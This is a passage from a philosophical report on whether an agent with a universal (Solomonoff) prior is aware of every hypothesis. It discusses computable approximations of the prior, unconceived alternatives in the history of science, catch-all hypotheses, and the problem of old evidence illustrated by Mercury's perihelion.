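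Other agents have no such expectation. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, model someone who is certain of a mistaken account of cause and effect and then sees something that it rules out. Their example is a colonial governor in India who pays a bounty for dead cobras and finds that people have begun to breed them. Ordinary conditionalization would require him to divide by zero, because he had given what he saw a probability of zero. Halpern and colleagues therefore give the agent a family of probability distributions, one for each set of causal models that the evidence might not rule out, with consistency conditions between them. When the evidence rules out all the models he believed possible, he switches to the distribution for the models that remain.

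These backup distributions are part of the analyst's description, and the governor need not know how he would react to such a surprise. The set of causal models is fixed and finite, so the analyst can list them all, while the governor acts on only some of them. Halpern and colleagues note that an agent who gives every model positive probability is never surprised in this way and needs no backup distribution. The same holds for an ideal agent with a universal prior, which gives every computable hypothesis positive probability.

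The governor corrects his mistake only because his policy produces evidence against it. Halpern and colleagues contrast him with an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, convinced that the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises each time, as the tribe expects, so nothing it observes gives it a reason to consider another account.

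## What computable approximations of the universal prior contain

A bounded agent has to use a finite approximation of the universal prior. The models of unawareness allow her to use a small part of the prior while the analyst has all of it, but they don't specify which part. That depends on how she approximates the prior. She can limit the length and running time of programs, penalize slow programs, or keep only a class of simple hypotheses. Some researchers have also trained neural networks to approximate the prior.

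### Cutting off long and slow programs

Three infinities stand between Solomonoff's prior and a computer: there are infinitely many programs, some run forever, and some never stop printing. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, remove all three. They consider only programs of at most L bits, stop each after s steps, and ignore output beyond n symbols. The weight of a string x with at most n symbols is then

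$$M_{s,L,n}(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,|p| \le L,\; U^s(p) = x*} 2^{-|p|}$$

where the sum covers the programs whose output begins with x within s steps. A computer can calculate this, and as the three limits grow the result rises to Solomonoff's prior.

If the agent applied a limit of five bits to the earlier list of three programs, she would lose the ten-bit one. The eleventh symbol would then rule out both remaining programs, and she would have nothing to conditionalize on. With a limit of a million bits, she can fit any string of slightly under a million symbols, because some program copies it out, but she may run out of programs after that.

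The time limit, by contrast, can exclude very simple hypotheses. Putnam's diagonal construction, applied to this prior, produces a sequence that the prior predicts no better than a coin toss. A program that generates this sequence has to encode the construction and the three limits, which might take a few hundred bits. If L is a million, the program is short enough to be on the list. It is excluded because it has to run every program on the list before it can print a symbol, which takes more than s steps.

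The method also takes far too much computation to use. To be sure of including a particular 300-bit hypothesis, the agent would have to try 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, strings. A reader called gjm, commenting on *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021) by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote that any limit high enough to be useful would be out of reach even if we turned the observable universe into a computer and ran it for as long as the universe has existed. Another reader objected that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences is an abridged Solomonoff predictor and is useful. It is, but it contains sequences that people submitted, so a search there finds only what somebody has already thought of.

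### Penalizing slow programs

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, published in 2002, gives a program less weight the longer it runs, with no fixed time limit. In a simple variant, a program of L bits that needs t steps to print a string contributes 2⁻ᴸ/t to the string's weight. By the dominance argument, if such a program prints a sequence, the agent's total log loss on that sequence is at most L + log₂ t bits. The table gives this bound for a 20-bit program.

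| Steps needed to print n symbols | Limit after 1,000 symbols | Limit after 1,000,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| n | 30 bits | 40 bits |
| n² | 40 bits | 60 bits |
| 4ⁿ | 2,020 bits | 2,000,020 bits |

Giving every symbol a probability of 1/2 loses 1,000 bits over 1,000 symbols and 1,000,000 bits over 1,000,000 symbols, so the guarantee in the last row is useless. The weight of such a slow program also falls further and further behind the weight of programs that copy out the data, so no amount of evidence will lead the agent to favor it. The speed prior can therefore learn patterns that a fast program produces, but not those that need exponentially growing computation of this kind.

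The speed penalty makes the prior computable. Under Solomonoff's weights, a ten-bit program that has printed nothing after a trillion steps might still print a given string later and add 1/1024 to the string's weight. With the speed penalty, the programs still running after N steps can add at most 1/N in total, so the agent knows how far off her estimate could be. The commenter gjm made the same point about penalizing computations that use a lot of resources in general.

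The penalty also brings back zero priors. Printing n symbols takes at least n steps, so no string of n symbols can have a weight above 1/n. The law that every symbol in the sequence is 0 therefore has probability zero, as "all ravens are black" did under the evenly spread prior. Even so, the agent soon predicts the next 0 with near certainty.

### Averaging over context trees

A third approach keeps only hypotheses that a computer can average over quickly. A context tree specifies how far back to look before predicting the next symbol. For example, a tree might give a 90 percent probability that a 0 follows a 1, but make the prediction after a 0 depend also on the symbol before it. There are 458,330 binary trees with a depth of at most five, and the number grows rapidly with depth. Context tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression, can still calculate the exact average over all of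 them, using computation per symbol proportional to the depth.

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, built an agent on this method and presented it as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. The agent predicts with an extended version of context tree weighting and chooses actions by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and favors the actions that do well in them. The paper reports encouraging results in several environments that were unknown to the agent, involved chance and were only partly observable. The agent learned simple games, including a version of Pac-Man.

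This is good evidence that a mixture over context trees is useful, but the class it covers is far smaller than the class of computable hypotheses. It is essentially the class Carnap retreated to in his reply to Putnam. For example, a very short program can print a sequence that repeats thirty 0s followed by a 1. But a predictor with trees of depth 24 has the same context after 24 zeros as after 30, so it never learns when the 1 is due and keeps losing about 4.1 bits per block, however many blocks it sees.

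### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to get closer to the full prior by training neural networks on the outputs of random programs. They repeatedly sampled a program, ran it, and trained the network to predict its output with as little log loss as possible. The predictor with the lowest average loss is the mixture of all the programs, weighted by how often they are sampled. A network would therefore converge to the prior with cut-offs, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one, if it could represent this mixture and its training found it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic.

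Most random programs do nothing interesting. In the small programming language used in the experiments, changing how programs were sampled produced 137 times as many interesting ones. The study proves that such a change preserves universality under mild conditions, including that every possible program keeps a positive probability.

The networks were Transformers, the design behind most language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. One test used data from random context trees, for which context tree weighting gives the best possible predictions. On 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols, with trees up to 24 deep, the largest Transformer and the largest LSTM matched context tree weighting. LSTMs also handled sequences of 1,024 symbols. With data from random programs, larger models did better, and large Transformers applied what they had learned to other tasks.

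The result on context trees shows that a network can learn to act like a mixture over a very large class. But nobody can calculate Solomonoff's predictions, so we can't check in the same way how close the networks came to the universal prior. The networks also can't have been trained on most of the programs within their cut-offs, since a particular 40-bit program turns up about once in a trillion fair random draws. How a network handles the other programs depends on how it generalizes.

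Networks don't always generalize best to the shortest rules. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of network on strings that begin with b and contain an even number of a's. They then gave the networks the beginning of a string and checked whether the completed string had an even number of a's. LSTMs succeeded 93 percent of the time and Transformers 39 percent, which is below the 50 percent expected by chance. The two had almost the same test loss. The Transformers' results varied widely across the five training runs. Transformers did best on more complex languages, such as those with matching brackets.

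### Work since 2025

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2025) compares networks to Solomonoff's prior more directly. As Sterkenburg describes it, the study examines networks that compute Boolean functions, which map yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output. Random parameter settings produce some functions much more often than others. A function's probability roughly halves with each extra bit in its compressed length, measured with a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression. Mingard and colleagues see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction, because the network includes every hypothesis in principle and gives simple ones much higher probability.

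Here "every hypothesis" means every function of a fixed number of inputs. With seven inputs there are 2¹²⁸ of these, a finite number, so a network can cover them all without being universal in Solomonoff's sense. The measure of simplicity is also narrower, because a compression program cannot compress the binary digits of pi even though a short program prints them. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but doubts that this prior is a proxy for a universal one. Every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so it gives more weight to what is simple by that measure.

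Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how well a predictor does if it only comes close to the ideal mixture. They measure closeness by η, the predictor's extra log loss in total when the mixture itself generates the data. For a hypothesis with weight w, they show that the total squared error is at most about

$$1.1\left(\log_2 \frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

The first term is the usual penalty for a small weight w. The second grows much faster as w shrinks, and Li and Teng prove that the worst case is about this bad.

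The proof changes the ideal predictor in one place. Suppose the mixture gives the opening of some sequence a probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. After that opening, the altered predictor assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of the next 1,048 symbols, and otherwise it predicts as before. The opening is so rare that this change raises the average loss by only a thousandth of a bit. On the sequence itself, the altered predictor's total squared error is at least 524, whereas the ideal predictor's is at most about 14 if the sequence also has a weight of 2⁻²⁰. If the opening had a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰, the altered predictor could guess this way for about 10⁸⁷ symbols with the same increase in average loss.

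A network can come extremely close to the lowest possible training loss and still behave as if it were unaware of a hypothesis that the mixture includes. This is worse than de facto unawareness in an ideal agent, which would need only 20 or 300 well-predicted symbols to catch up. The results are much better on average, since the expected extra error is only proportional to η when hypotheses are drawn according to their prior weights. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why models do well on benchmarks and badly in rare situations. They recommend adding training data for important but underrepresented tasks, which works only for tasks that somebody has thought of.

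Their bound also implies that if a predictor's total gap η from the mixture is finite, its total error is finite on every hypothesis in the mixture. No computable predictor can have a finite gap from the universal mixture, because for each one the diagonal construction gives a computable sequence on which its total error is infinite. A real network can therefore stay close to the universal mixture only on sequences up to some length.

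*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) instead describes an ideal for this kind of training, a prior over universal priors. The paper acknowledges that this ideal is as uncomputable as Solomonoff's method and that its suggestions may be equally impractical.

### Approximations that never agree

In a 1997 article, Solomonoff wrote that his prior could serve as a "gold standard" for induction although no program can calculate it. On this view, real agents should approximate it as well as they can. Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that this defence conflicts with another defence of the prior.

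Critics say that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary, and defenders reply that it doesn't matter in the long run, since priors based on different machines almost surely converge. The proof of convergence requires the two priors to agree about which events have probability zero. Defenders also answer the objection that the prior is uncomputable by proposing computable approximations, but these may not meet that requirement, because every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may exclude different ones.

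Suppose two gamblers both consider the hypothesis that a coin is fair, but only the first gambler's budget includes the program for alternating tosses, to which she gives a probability of one half. If the coin alternates for 20 tosses, she becomes almost certain that it will continue, while the second gambler still gives heads a probability of one half on each toss and always will. From the start, the first gambler gave this disagreement a probability of one half. Neth cites a general theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something another excludes, it must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

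We could accept only approximations that agree about what has probability zero. Neth objects that these approximations would all rule out the same computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff's prior was supposed to avoid. Even if everyone agreed on one universal machine, two approximations of its prior could still disagree forever.

Neth also considers a defender who says that the uncomputable prior is her real prior and the approximation is only a tool for reporting it. He grants that this would avoid the dilemma, but doubts that any physical agent can have an uncomputable prior. If he is right, the completeness claim describes a prior she doesn't have, and she can use only the hypotheses in the approximation.

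### Whether a larger budget helps

Sterkenburg argues that calling a predictor an approximation of Solomonoff's prior tells us almost nothing about it, because we can choose a universal machine and cut-offs that make any computable predictor an approximation. For example, the machine V requires a million 1s before any program except its favored one, so with any length limit below a million bits, only the favored program prints anything. If that program prints 0 forever, a predictor containing only that hypothesis counts as an approximation of a universal prior. Sterkenburg concludes that the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

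The essay *when does rationality as search have nontrivial implications* objects to the gold standard itself. Many ideal theories start with a set S of practical strategies and recommend a rule R that searches all of S and follows whichever strategy has worked best. R is usually too demanding to be in S. Any strategy an agent can actually run, including one that averages over hypotheses, is a single member of S. According to the essay, a strong chess player doesn't even approximately consult all possible players and weight their advice by past results. She may choose the same moves as that rule, but the rule doesn't explain why she plays well.

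The same is true of truncated sums. The first ten terms of one well-known series for pi give 3.04, and the first term of another gives 3.1415927. Both series add up to pi, so their shared limit can't explain why the second is so much more accurate when we stop early.

The best reply is that a larger budget covers more. On a fixed machine, raising the limits on length and time never removes a program and eventually adds any program we name. Yudkowsky defends this view in a comment on *Excerpt from Arbital Solomonoff induction dialogue* (Ngo, 2021). He imagines a finite computer whose speed and memory are given by Graham's number, which is far too large to write out in digits. He says that a simple cut-off version of Solomonoff induction on this computer would do as well as full Solomonoff induction for all practical purposes, except in encounters with agents of equal size. His reason is that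 the computer would have more than enough room for our physical universe as a hypothesis. Another commenter, Jameson Quinn, had pointed out that two methods with the same limit can perform very differently with the same finite resources.

I think Quinn and Yudkowsky are both right, because Quinn's point is about which method is best for a given computing budget, while Yudkowsky's is about what a big enough budget would include. If an agent's computer were vastly larger than the world she was trying to predict, the completeness claim would be nearly true of her. But real agents' computers are small parts of the world.

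### Hypotheses outside the budget

An agent who has only the hypotheses in her approximation can't tell that any are missing. By the earlier tests of evidence and stakes, she is unaware of any program beyond her length limit. Raising the limit would be awareness growth, even though the universal prior would determine the new programs' weights. A commenter on the essay about rationality as search wanted a theory of bounded reasoning to include operations for adding hypotheses, to capture the reply "Because I didn't think of it; now that I have, I do."

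The time limit is different, because people can conceive of hypotheses that they can't run. Suppose a stranger offers a woman bets on a stream of symbols, and someone suggests to her that each symbol depends on the smallest prime factor of the next number in a public list of 600-digit numbers. The hypothesis takes one sentence to state, but she can't calculate its predictions in time to use them, so a prior with a realistic time limit leaves it out. She can still refuse to bet because the stranger may have chosen the numbers and know their factors. She is aware of a hypothesis that her approximation of the universal prior doesn't contain.

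## The historical record of theories nobody had conceived

Scientists are bounded agents, and some of their best theories occurred to nobody until long after the evidence for them was available. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that past scientists routinely failed to conceive of alternatives that the evidence of their time supported well and that later scientists accepted. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives, and he infers that our own best theories probably also have rivals that nobody has conceived.

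Stanford argues against scientific realism, the view that our best theories are at least roughly true. The physicist Pierre Duhem had raised a similar worry in 1906. In geometry, if one of two contradictory theorems is false, the other must be true. But if light isn't a stream of particles, it doesn't follow that it is a wave, because it might be something nobody has imagined. Eliminating rivals supports the remaining theory only if the list of rivals was complete.

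### Darwin and heredity

In 1868 Charles Darwin published a theory of heredity called pangenesis. He supposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, called gemmules, which gather in the reproductive organs. The child grows from its parents' gemmules, and its arms resemble its mother's because her arms contributed particles. The theory also explained how a change to a parent's body during life could pass to the child, as Darwin believed it could.

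Darwin's cousin Francis Galton tested the idea by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colors and breeding from them. If gemmules travelled in the blood, the young should have shown traces of the donors. They didn't, and Darwin replied that he had never said the gemmules were in the blood.

In the 1870s Galton proposed a different explanation, that the fertilized egg contains a stock of hereditary material, part of which develops into the body while the rest passes to the next generation. On this view, parent and child resemble each other because both come from the same stock, much as two books printed from the same plates match although neither was copied from the other. August Weismann later built his theory of heredity on a similar separation between the body and the material that passes on.

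Stanford claims that Darwin never considered an explanation of this kind while defending pangenesis, and failed to grasp it when Galton presented it to him. The explanation fitted the facts of resemblance about as well as pangenesis did. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, two years before Darwin's book, but hardly anyone noticed their importance until 1900. One person can conceive of a theory while other scientists remain unaware of it.

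Realists reply that scientists today are more numerous and better equipped, so they are less likely to miss a good alternative. Stanford answers that our theories are more successful than past ones, but the people who think them up are as limited as ever. Realists also reply that the successful parts of old theories survived, and that we can trust the corresponding parts of ours. Stanford objects that we can identify those parts only with hindsight.

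*Presume It Not* (2017) defends the biologists. It maintains that they have long known the danger of accepting a theory because it gives the best available explanation, and that they avoid such inferences where they can and make modest claims where they can't. This fits some of the facts, since Darwin called pangenesis a provisional hypothesis and Galton did his transfusions to find out whether gemmules existed. But the defense concerns how much confidence biologists placed in their theories, and someone can be suitably modest about a theory without having thought of the true one.

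### What the record can show about ideal reasoners

Stanford's induction is based on human scientists, and an agent with a universal prior doesn't belong to that population. Even before seeing any breeding records, such an agent would have given some weight to programs that make the same predictions about them as Galton's theory. A defender of the completeness claim can therefore accept every case in Stanford's book and reply that Darwin's prior wasn't universal. More cases of human scientists wouldn't refute this reply.

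The record shows that a bounded reasoner's unawareness can last for decades even while he works hard on the problem. According to *The Darwin of pangenesis* (2010), Darwin first formulated pangenesis in the 1840s to fit the physiology of that time, so by 1868 it no longer matched what biologists had learned about cells.

Steele and Stefánsson distinguish new concepts, such as the electron before the late nineteenth century, from new combinations of familiar ones, such as a planet-wide greenhouse effect. Galton's theory was a new combination. Darwin already had the concepts for it, since he believed in hereditary particles and had explained the resemblance between species by their common ancestry.

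Estimating a rate from the record is harder. Stanford's three main cases are Darwin, Galton and Weismann. Given three failures in three cases, Laplace's rule would put the chance that the next theory also has an unconceived rival at 80 percent. But Stanford chose the cases, and all three come from one field. The record is also biased in the opposite direction, because historians can only count failures where somebody later conceived the missing alternative.

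### The catch-all hypothesis

A scientist who takes Stanford seriously might want to reserve some probability for theories she hasn't thought of. In 1970, the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony suggested doing this by assigning probabilities to the hypotheses that people have seriously proposed and to a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of them is true.

To update on evidence E, a Bayesian agent needs the probability of E under each hypothesis, and the catch-all makes this difficult. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, give the example of a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. A clean kitchen infects 1 percent of its dishes and a dirty one infects 20 percent. All five tests come out positive, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion if the kitchen is clean and 0.00032 if it is dirty.

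Suppose she had given each of these hypotheses 45 percent and the catch-all 10 percent. If the catch-all makes five positives certain, the probability of a dirty kitchen falls to 0.14 percent. If it gives them a probability of 1 in 32, the probability of a dirty kitchen is 4.4 percent, and if it gives them one chance in a million, 99.9 percent. "Neither of the above" gives no reason to prefer one of these figures, because the probability of five positives under it is an average over theories nobody has formulated, weighted by priors nobody has assigned.

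Shimony himself advised against giving the catch-all a numerical prior. In 1992, the philosopher John Earman discussed a scheme in which it does have one, and each new theory takes its probability from the catch-all without changing the probabilities of the old theories. He was dissatisfied with this scheme because later theories get smaller and smaller priors, so eventually a new one starts too low to have a realistic chance. It also doesn't describe revolutions in which the whole space of possibilities changes.

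### Filling the catch-all with programs

A universal prior gives the catch-all definite contents. Let T be the set of theories that the scientist has formulated as programs. The catch-all, C, is then every other hypothesis in the universal mixture, and

$$P(E \mid C) = \frac{\sum_{j \notin T} w(j)\,\mu_j(E)}{\sum_{j \notin T} w(j)}$$

Take the three programs from the beginning of the report, and add an eight-bit program that treats each symbol as a fair coin toss. A scientist has thought of only two of the four, "print 0 forever" and "print 01 over and over". Her catch-all contains the coin, with a weight of 4/1024, and the ten-bit program that prints 01 five times and then 1 forever, with a weight of 1/1024. It starts with 3 percent of the total probability. For the string 01010101011, the coin gives 1/2048 and the ten-bit program gives 1, so the catch-all's likelihood is

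$$\frac{4 \times \tfrac{1}{2048} + 1 \times 1}{5} \approx 0.20$$

The second symbol refutes "print 0 forever". The eleventh refutes "print 01 over and over", and the catch-all's probability then jumps from 3 to 100 percent. This jump would be a useful signal to look for a new theory. Wenmackers and Romeijn leave that decision outside their model, whereas here the agent can base it on her probabilities. The catch-all will also still contain a theory that allows the data, since the full mixture gives every finite string a positive probability.

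However, the scientist cannot use it, because no program can calculate either sum in the formula. The number also depends on the universal machine, and we can choose one that gives the catch-all a starting probability of 99 percent or of almost zero.

The sum over all other programs also includes many that are longer ways of writing Newton's laws. These are not rivals to her theories, and evidence for Newton would raise their probability too. To remove them, she would need to determine which programs give the same probabilities as hers, and no general method can do this.

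A scientist who knew the exact probability of the catch-all would learn only that her own theories had probably failed. Most members of the catch-all are programs that nobody has read, and few of them resemble anything a scientist would propose. Darwin could have used the universal catch-all to learn that pangenesis was doing badly and to predict his next litter of rabbits, but he would still have had to think of Galton's idea himself.

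### Mercury in 1915

Mercury's perihelion, its closest point to the sun, shifts slightly with every orbit. The pull of the other planets accounts for most of the shift. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported an unexplained remainder of 38 arcseconds per century, and later work raised it to about 43, or roughly an eightieth of a degree. In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, implies an extra shift of 43 arcseconds per century. Physicists have regarded this as strong evidence for the theory ever since.

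Newtonian gravity could not account for a small part of the advance of Mercury's perihelion, and general relativity could. In 1980 Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayesianism seems unable to count this as support for general relativity. Astronomers had conditionalized on the unexplained advance decades before 1915, so by the usual rule it could no longer raise the theory's probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn think the trouble starts earlier, because before Einstein nobody had a probability for general relativity that the evidence could raise.

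An ideal agent with a universal prior would have had general relativity in her mixture throughout, and its weight would have grown as astronomers recorded Mercury's positions. Her beliefs would not have changed in November 1915, when Einstein presented the theory. In this sense, Hutter's claim to avoid the problem is correct.

In 1915 physicists learned that general relativity existed and that it implied the 43 arcseconds, but they learned no new fact about Mercury. Einstein had needed years to reach this result, and an earlier version of his theory had given only 18 arcseconds. Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that a theory is confirmed by the discovery that it implies the old evidence. Wenmackers and Romeijn are sympathetic to this approach, but they note that it assumes the agent already assigns the theory a probability.

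Once physicists have the theory, they can also apply Hutter's rule, which gives it a prior based on its description length and then counts the old evidence. *Problem of Old Evidence*, a page on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, justifies trusting a short theory by arguing that Einstein's is too succinct to contain hidden information about Mercury.

Einstein compared his result with an observed value of 45 arcseconds, give or take 5. If we treat the 5 as a standard deviation and assume the errors follow a bell curve, the observation is about 2⁵⁸ times as probable under general relativity as under Newton's theory, which predicts no remainder. Under this rule, general relativity would therefore become more probable than Newton's theory if its program is less than 58 bits longer. Nobody could measure this difference in length in 1915, and nobody can now, because description lengths are uncomputable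 and the difference could easily vary by more than 58 bits between two reasonable universal machines.

The rule also gives less protection than it seems to against theories adjusted to fit the data. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, a number chosen to fit Mercury's orbit. Writing out the eight extra digits takes about 27 bits. Hall's law explains the remainder as well as Einstein's theory does, so on this evidence it beats Newton's by about 31 bits. It also beats general relativity, unless Einstein's program is less than 27 bits longer than Newton's. Further evidence refuted Hall's law, which would shift the closest point of the moon's orbit by about 140 arcseconds a century. By 1903 Ernest Brown's calculations of the moon's motion had ruled out such a shift.

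In 1915, Einstein emphasized that he had explained the anomalous precession of Mercury's orbit without any special hypothesis, and physicists who followed the derivation could see that it left him no constant to adjust. Counting adjustable constants is a crude version of Hutter's penalty for length, and people can do it without choosing a universal machine. But they can only do it for theories that somebody has already proposed.

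### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn propose a form of Bayesianism for agents who don't have all the hypotheses at the start. The agent includes a catch-all hypothesis with an unspecified prior τ, between 0 and 1, and an unspecified probability x for the evidence. In their example, an inspector tests whether a kitchen is dirty. Her probability that it is dirty depends on τ and x, so it has no definite value. The ratio between the probabilities of two hypotheses she has formulated does have a definite value, because the unknowns cancel. If she began with equal priors, then after five positive tests a dirty kitchen is 3.2 million times as probable as a clean one.

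Five positives were very unlikely even in a dirty kitchen, and this leads her to a third hypothesis, that contaminated test strips make every result positive. She takes it out of the catch-all, decides what prior it should have had, and applies the old evidence to it:

$$\frac{P(\text{strips} \mid E)}{P(\text{dirty} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{strips})}{P(\text{dirty})} \times \frac{1}{0.00032}$$

With equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen. The table gives her probabilities assuming that one of the hypotheses she has formulated is true.

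| Hypothesis | Before she thinks of the strips | After, with equal priors | After, with a 1% prior for the strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean kitchen | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |
| Dirty kitchen | over 99.9999% | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| Contaminated strips | not on the list | 99.97% | 98.4% |

The inspector has ordered no more dishes, but the old evidence now supports a new hypothesis. The ratio between a dirty and a clean kitchen stays at 3.2 million to one, as reverse Bayesianism would also require. She also now describes the evidence as five positive tests instead of five infected dishes.

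Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that the agent can usually ignore the catch-all and reason as an ordinary Bayesian within her current list of theories, bringing the catch-all back when the list changes. Earman's worry about dwindling shares doesn't arise, since τ has no definite value and may be as close to 1 as she likes.

Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that the inspector's beliefs are all conditional. She can't say how probable it is that the kitchen is dirty, only how probable it would be if her list contained the truth. To calculate an expected loss when deciding whether to close the restaurant, she would need a probability for the catch-all and a guess at how bad the unforeseen outcomes might be. A universal prior would supply the probabilities if she could compute them. In a footnote, Wenmackers and Romeijn mention that the hypotheses in their framework could be limited to computable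 ones, as in Solomonoff's theory. The inspector would still have to take new hypotheses out of the catch-all one at a time, because the existence of a complete list doesn't enable her to state what is on it.

Ordinary Bayesian agents eventually predict as well as the true hypothesis if it is on their list. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and De Heide, 2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's agents can lose this guarantee even after someone has proposed the true hypothesis, because people can keep proposing false hypotheses fitted to the data.

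Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 20 times, and someone else then proposes that it was bound to produce exactly those results and will now land heads forever. Under this hypothesis the results had a probability of 1, compared with about one in a million if the coin is fair. Even with a prior of 1 percent, the fitted hypothesis ends up with a posterior probability above 99.9 percent. A few more tosses will probably refute it, but by then someone may have proposed another hypothesis that fits all the results so far.

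Hutter's rule handles this case well. Specifying the 20 results takes about 20 bits, so the fitted hypothesis's prior is lower by a factor of about a million, which cancels its advantage from fitting them. Sterkenburg and De Heide instead have the agent treat a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past as well as she did, so it can gain support only from new evidence.

This restores a version of the guarantee, but by the same rule Mercury would have given general relativity no support in 1915. The theory's first big success would have come in 1919, when astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun and reported that the sun's gravity bent the starlight by about as much as Einstein had predicted, twice the amount expected from Newton. But Einstein was impressed by the Mercury result before the eclipse, and told a colleague that he had palpitations when his calculation agreed with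 the old observations.

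## Containing a hypothesis and recognizing what it says

Before 1915, a universal prior would have given weight to programs that predict Mercury's orbit as general relativity does. The third premise of the completeness claim implies that an agent with that prior would have been aware of general relativity. The premise equates having a program in the mixture with having thought of the theory, but a small example shows that they differ.

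### Programs carry no labels

Suppose a woman and her neighbor decide each week whether to help each other in the garden. Each week she records her choice and then his, writing 1 for helping and 0 for refusing. One short program takes her choices as given and predicts that he will help until she first refuses, then refuse in every later week. One would naturally call this the hypothesis that the neighbor is vengeful.

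The word "vengeful" appears nowhere in the program. If an electrician records two symbols a day, first whether the current stayed within its limit and then whether a lamp came on, the same program describes a fuse that blows the first time the current is too high. Whether the program expresses a theory about a grudge or a fuse depends on what the symbols record.

Two programs can also make the same predictions. One stores a single bit, which it changes when the woman first refuses. Another rereads the whole record every week, looking for a refusal. The first suggests that the neighbor bears a grudge, and the second that he keeps a diary and checks it. If the first program is 40 bits long and the second 44, the first starts with 16 times the weight. Because their predictions are identical, the ratio stays at 16 to 1 whatever he does. The agent's definite opinion about the grudge and the diary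 comes entirely from the lengths of the two programs on her universal machine.

Commenting on Yudkowsky's dialogue, Ian Televan called it wasteful that many programs print the same sequence. He imagined removing the duplicates, along with every string that isn't a valid program, until programs and sequences matched one to one. The whole difficulty is then in choosing the compiler, which translates programs into sequences. He suggested choosing it by how often sequences occur in our universe or by how much we care about them. But how much we care about a sequence depends on what it records, and the programs don't contain that information.

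### Propositions as sets of sequences

A universal prior gives probabilities to events, which are sets of infinite sequences. Each of the simplest events contains all the sequences that begin with a given string, such as 01. The rest come from combining these with "not", "and" and "or", possibly infinitely many at a time.

In the woman's notation, the proposition that she refuses in the first week and her neighbor refuses in the second holds for the sequences that begin with 0000, 0010, 0100 or 0110. The mixture gives it the sum of the probabilities of those four beginnings. If she had written 0 for helping and 1 for refusing, the same beginnings would describe a neighbor who returns a favor. If the record were a video of the garden gate, the proposition would correspond to an enormous set of pixel patterns that nobody could write down.

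"The neighbor is vengeful" is harder to match with an event, even in the simple notation, because it concerns what he would do and a sequence records only what he did. If we use the set of sequences in which he never helps again after her first refusal, we include every sequence in which she never refuses, so a neighbor she never provokes would count as vengeful however forgiving he is. If we also require at least one refusal, we leave out vengeful neighbors she never provokes. Hypotheses that take the agent's actions as input, like those of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, do better here because each one gives his response to every possible series of her choices.

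A similar problem arises for questions with several answers. Holliday treats awareness of an event as awareness of a yes-or-no question and extends this to questions such as which month Ann was born in. Roughly, the agent must be able to narrow any possibility she can entertain down to each of the twelve months. If her possibilities are streams of symbols, she has to divide the streams into twelve sets, but she has no good reason to put a stream that has nothing to do with Ann in one set rather than another.

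Most events also match no sentence, because all the sentences of a language can be put in one numbered list and the events cannot. If having a probability were enough for awareness, the agent would be aware of possibilities that nobody could ever state. The completeness claim is safer if it covers only programs, which can be listed, but then someone has to match the programs with propositions.

### Sorting programs by what they predict

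Suppose the woman has settled on her notation and calls a record vengeful if she refuses at some point and her neighbor never helps afterwards. She now wants to determine which programs print vengeful records. No general method can do this. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a property depends only on a program's output, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Rice's theorem is standard, but applying it to unawareness is my own step.

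The proof for vengeful records is short. Take any program q and build a second program r from it.

1. For the first week, r prints 01. The woman refuses and her neighbor helps.
2. For each later week, r runs q for one more step. It prints 10 if q is still running and 11 if q has stopped.

The neighbor never helps again if and only if q never stops. Anyone who could sort all programs into those with vengeful records and those without could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible. For example, if q searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and stops if it finds one, sorting r correctly would settle the conjecture.

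We can run all programs side by side and list each one in which the neighbor helps again after a refusal. But no search can list exactly the programs with vengeful records. If one did, we could run both searches until r turned up in one of them, and we would then know whether q stops.

In practice, this limits the agent less than it seems to. If she cares only about the next hundred weeks and puts a time limit on her programs, she can run each one and check its output. People can often prove what their own programs will do. And the theorem doesn't limit an ideal agent with a universal prior, since she can already do things that no program can. But even if she had every program's complete output, she would still have to know which outputs amount to vengeance.

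### What awareness requires

Premise 3 could still be true if awareness required very little. Philosophers and logicians use "awareness" in several senses, and an agent with a universal prior is aware in some of them.

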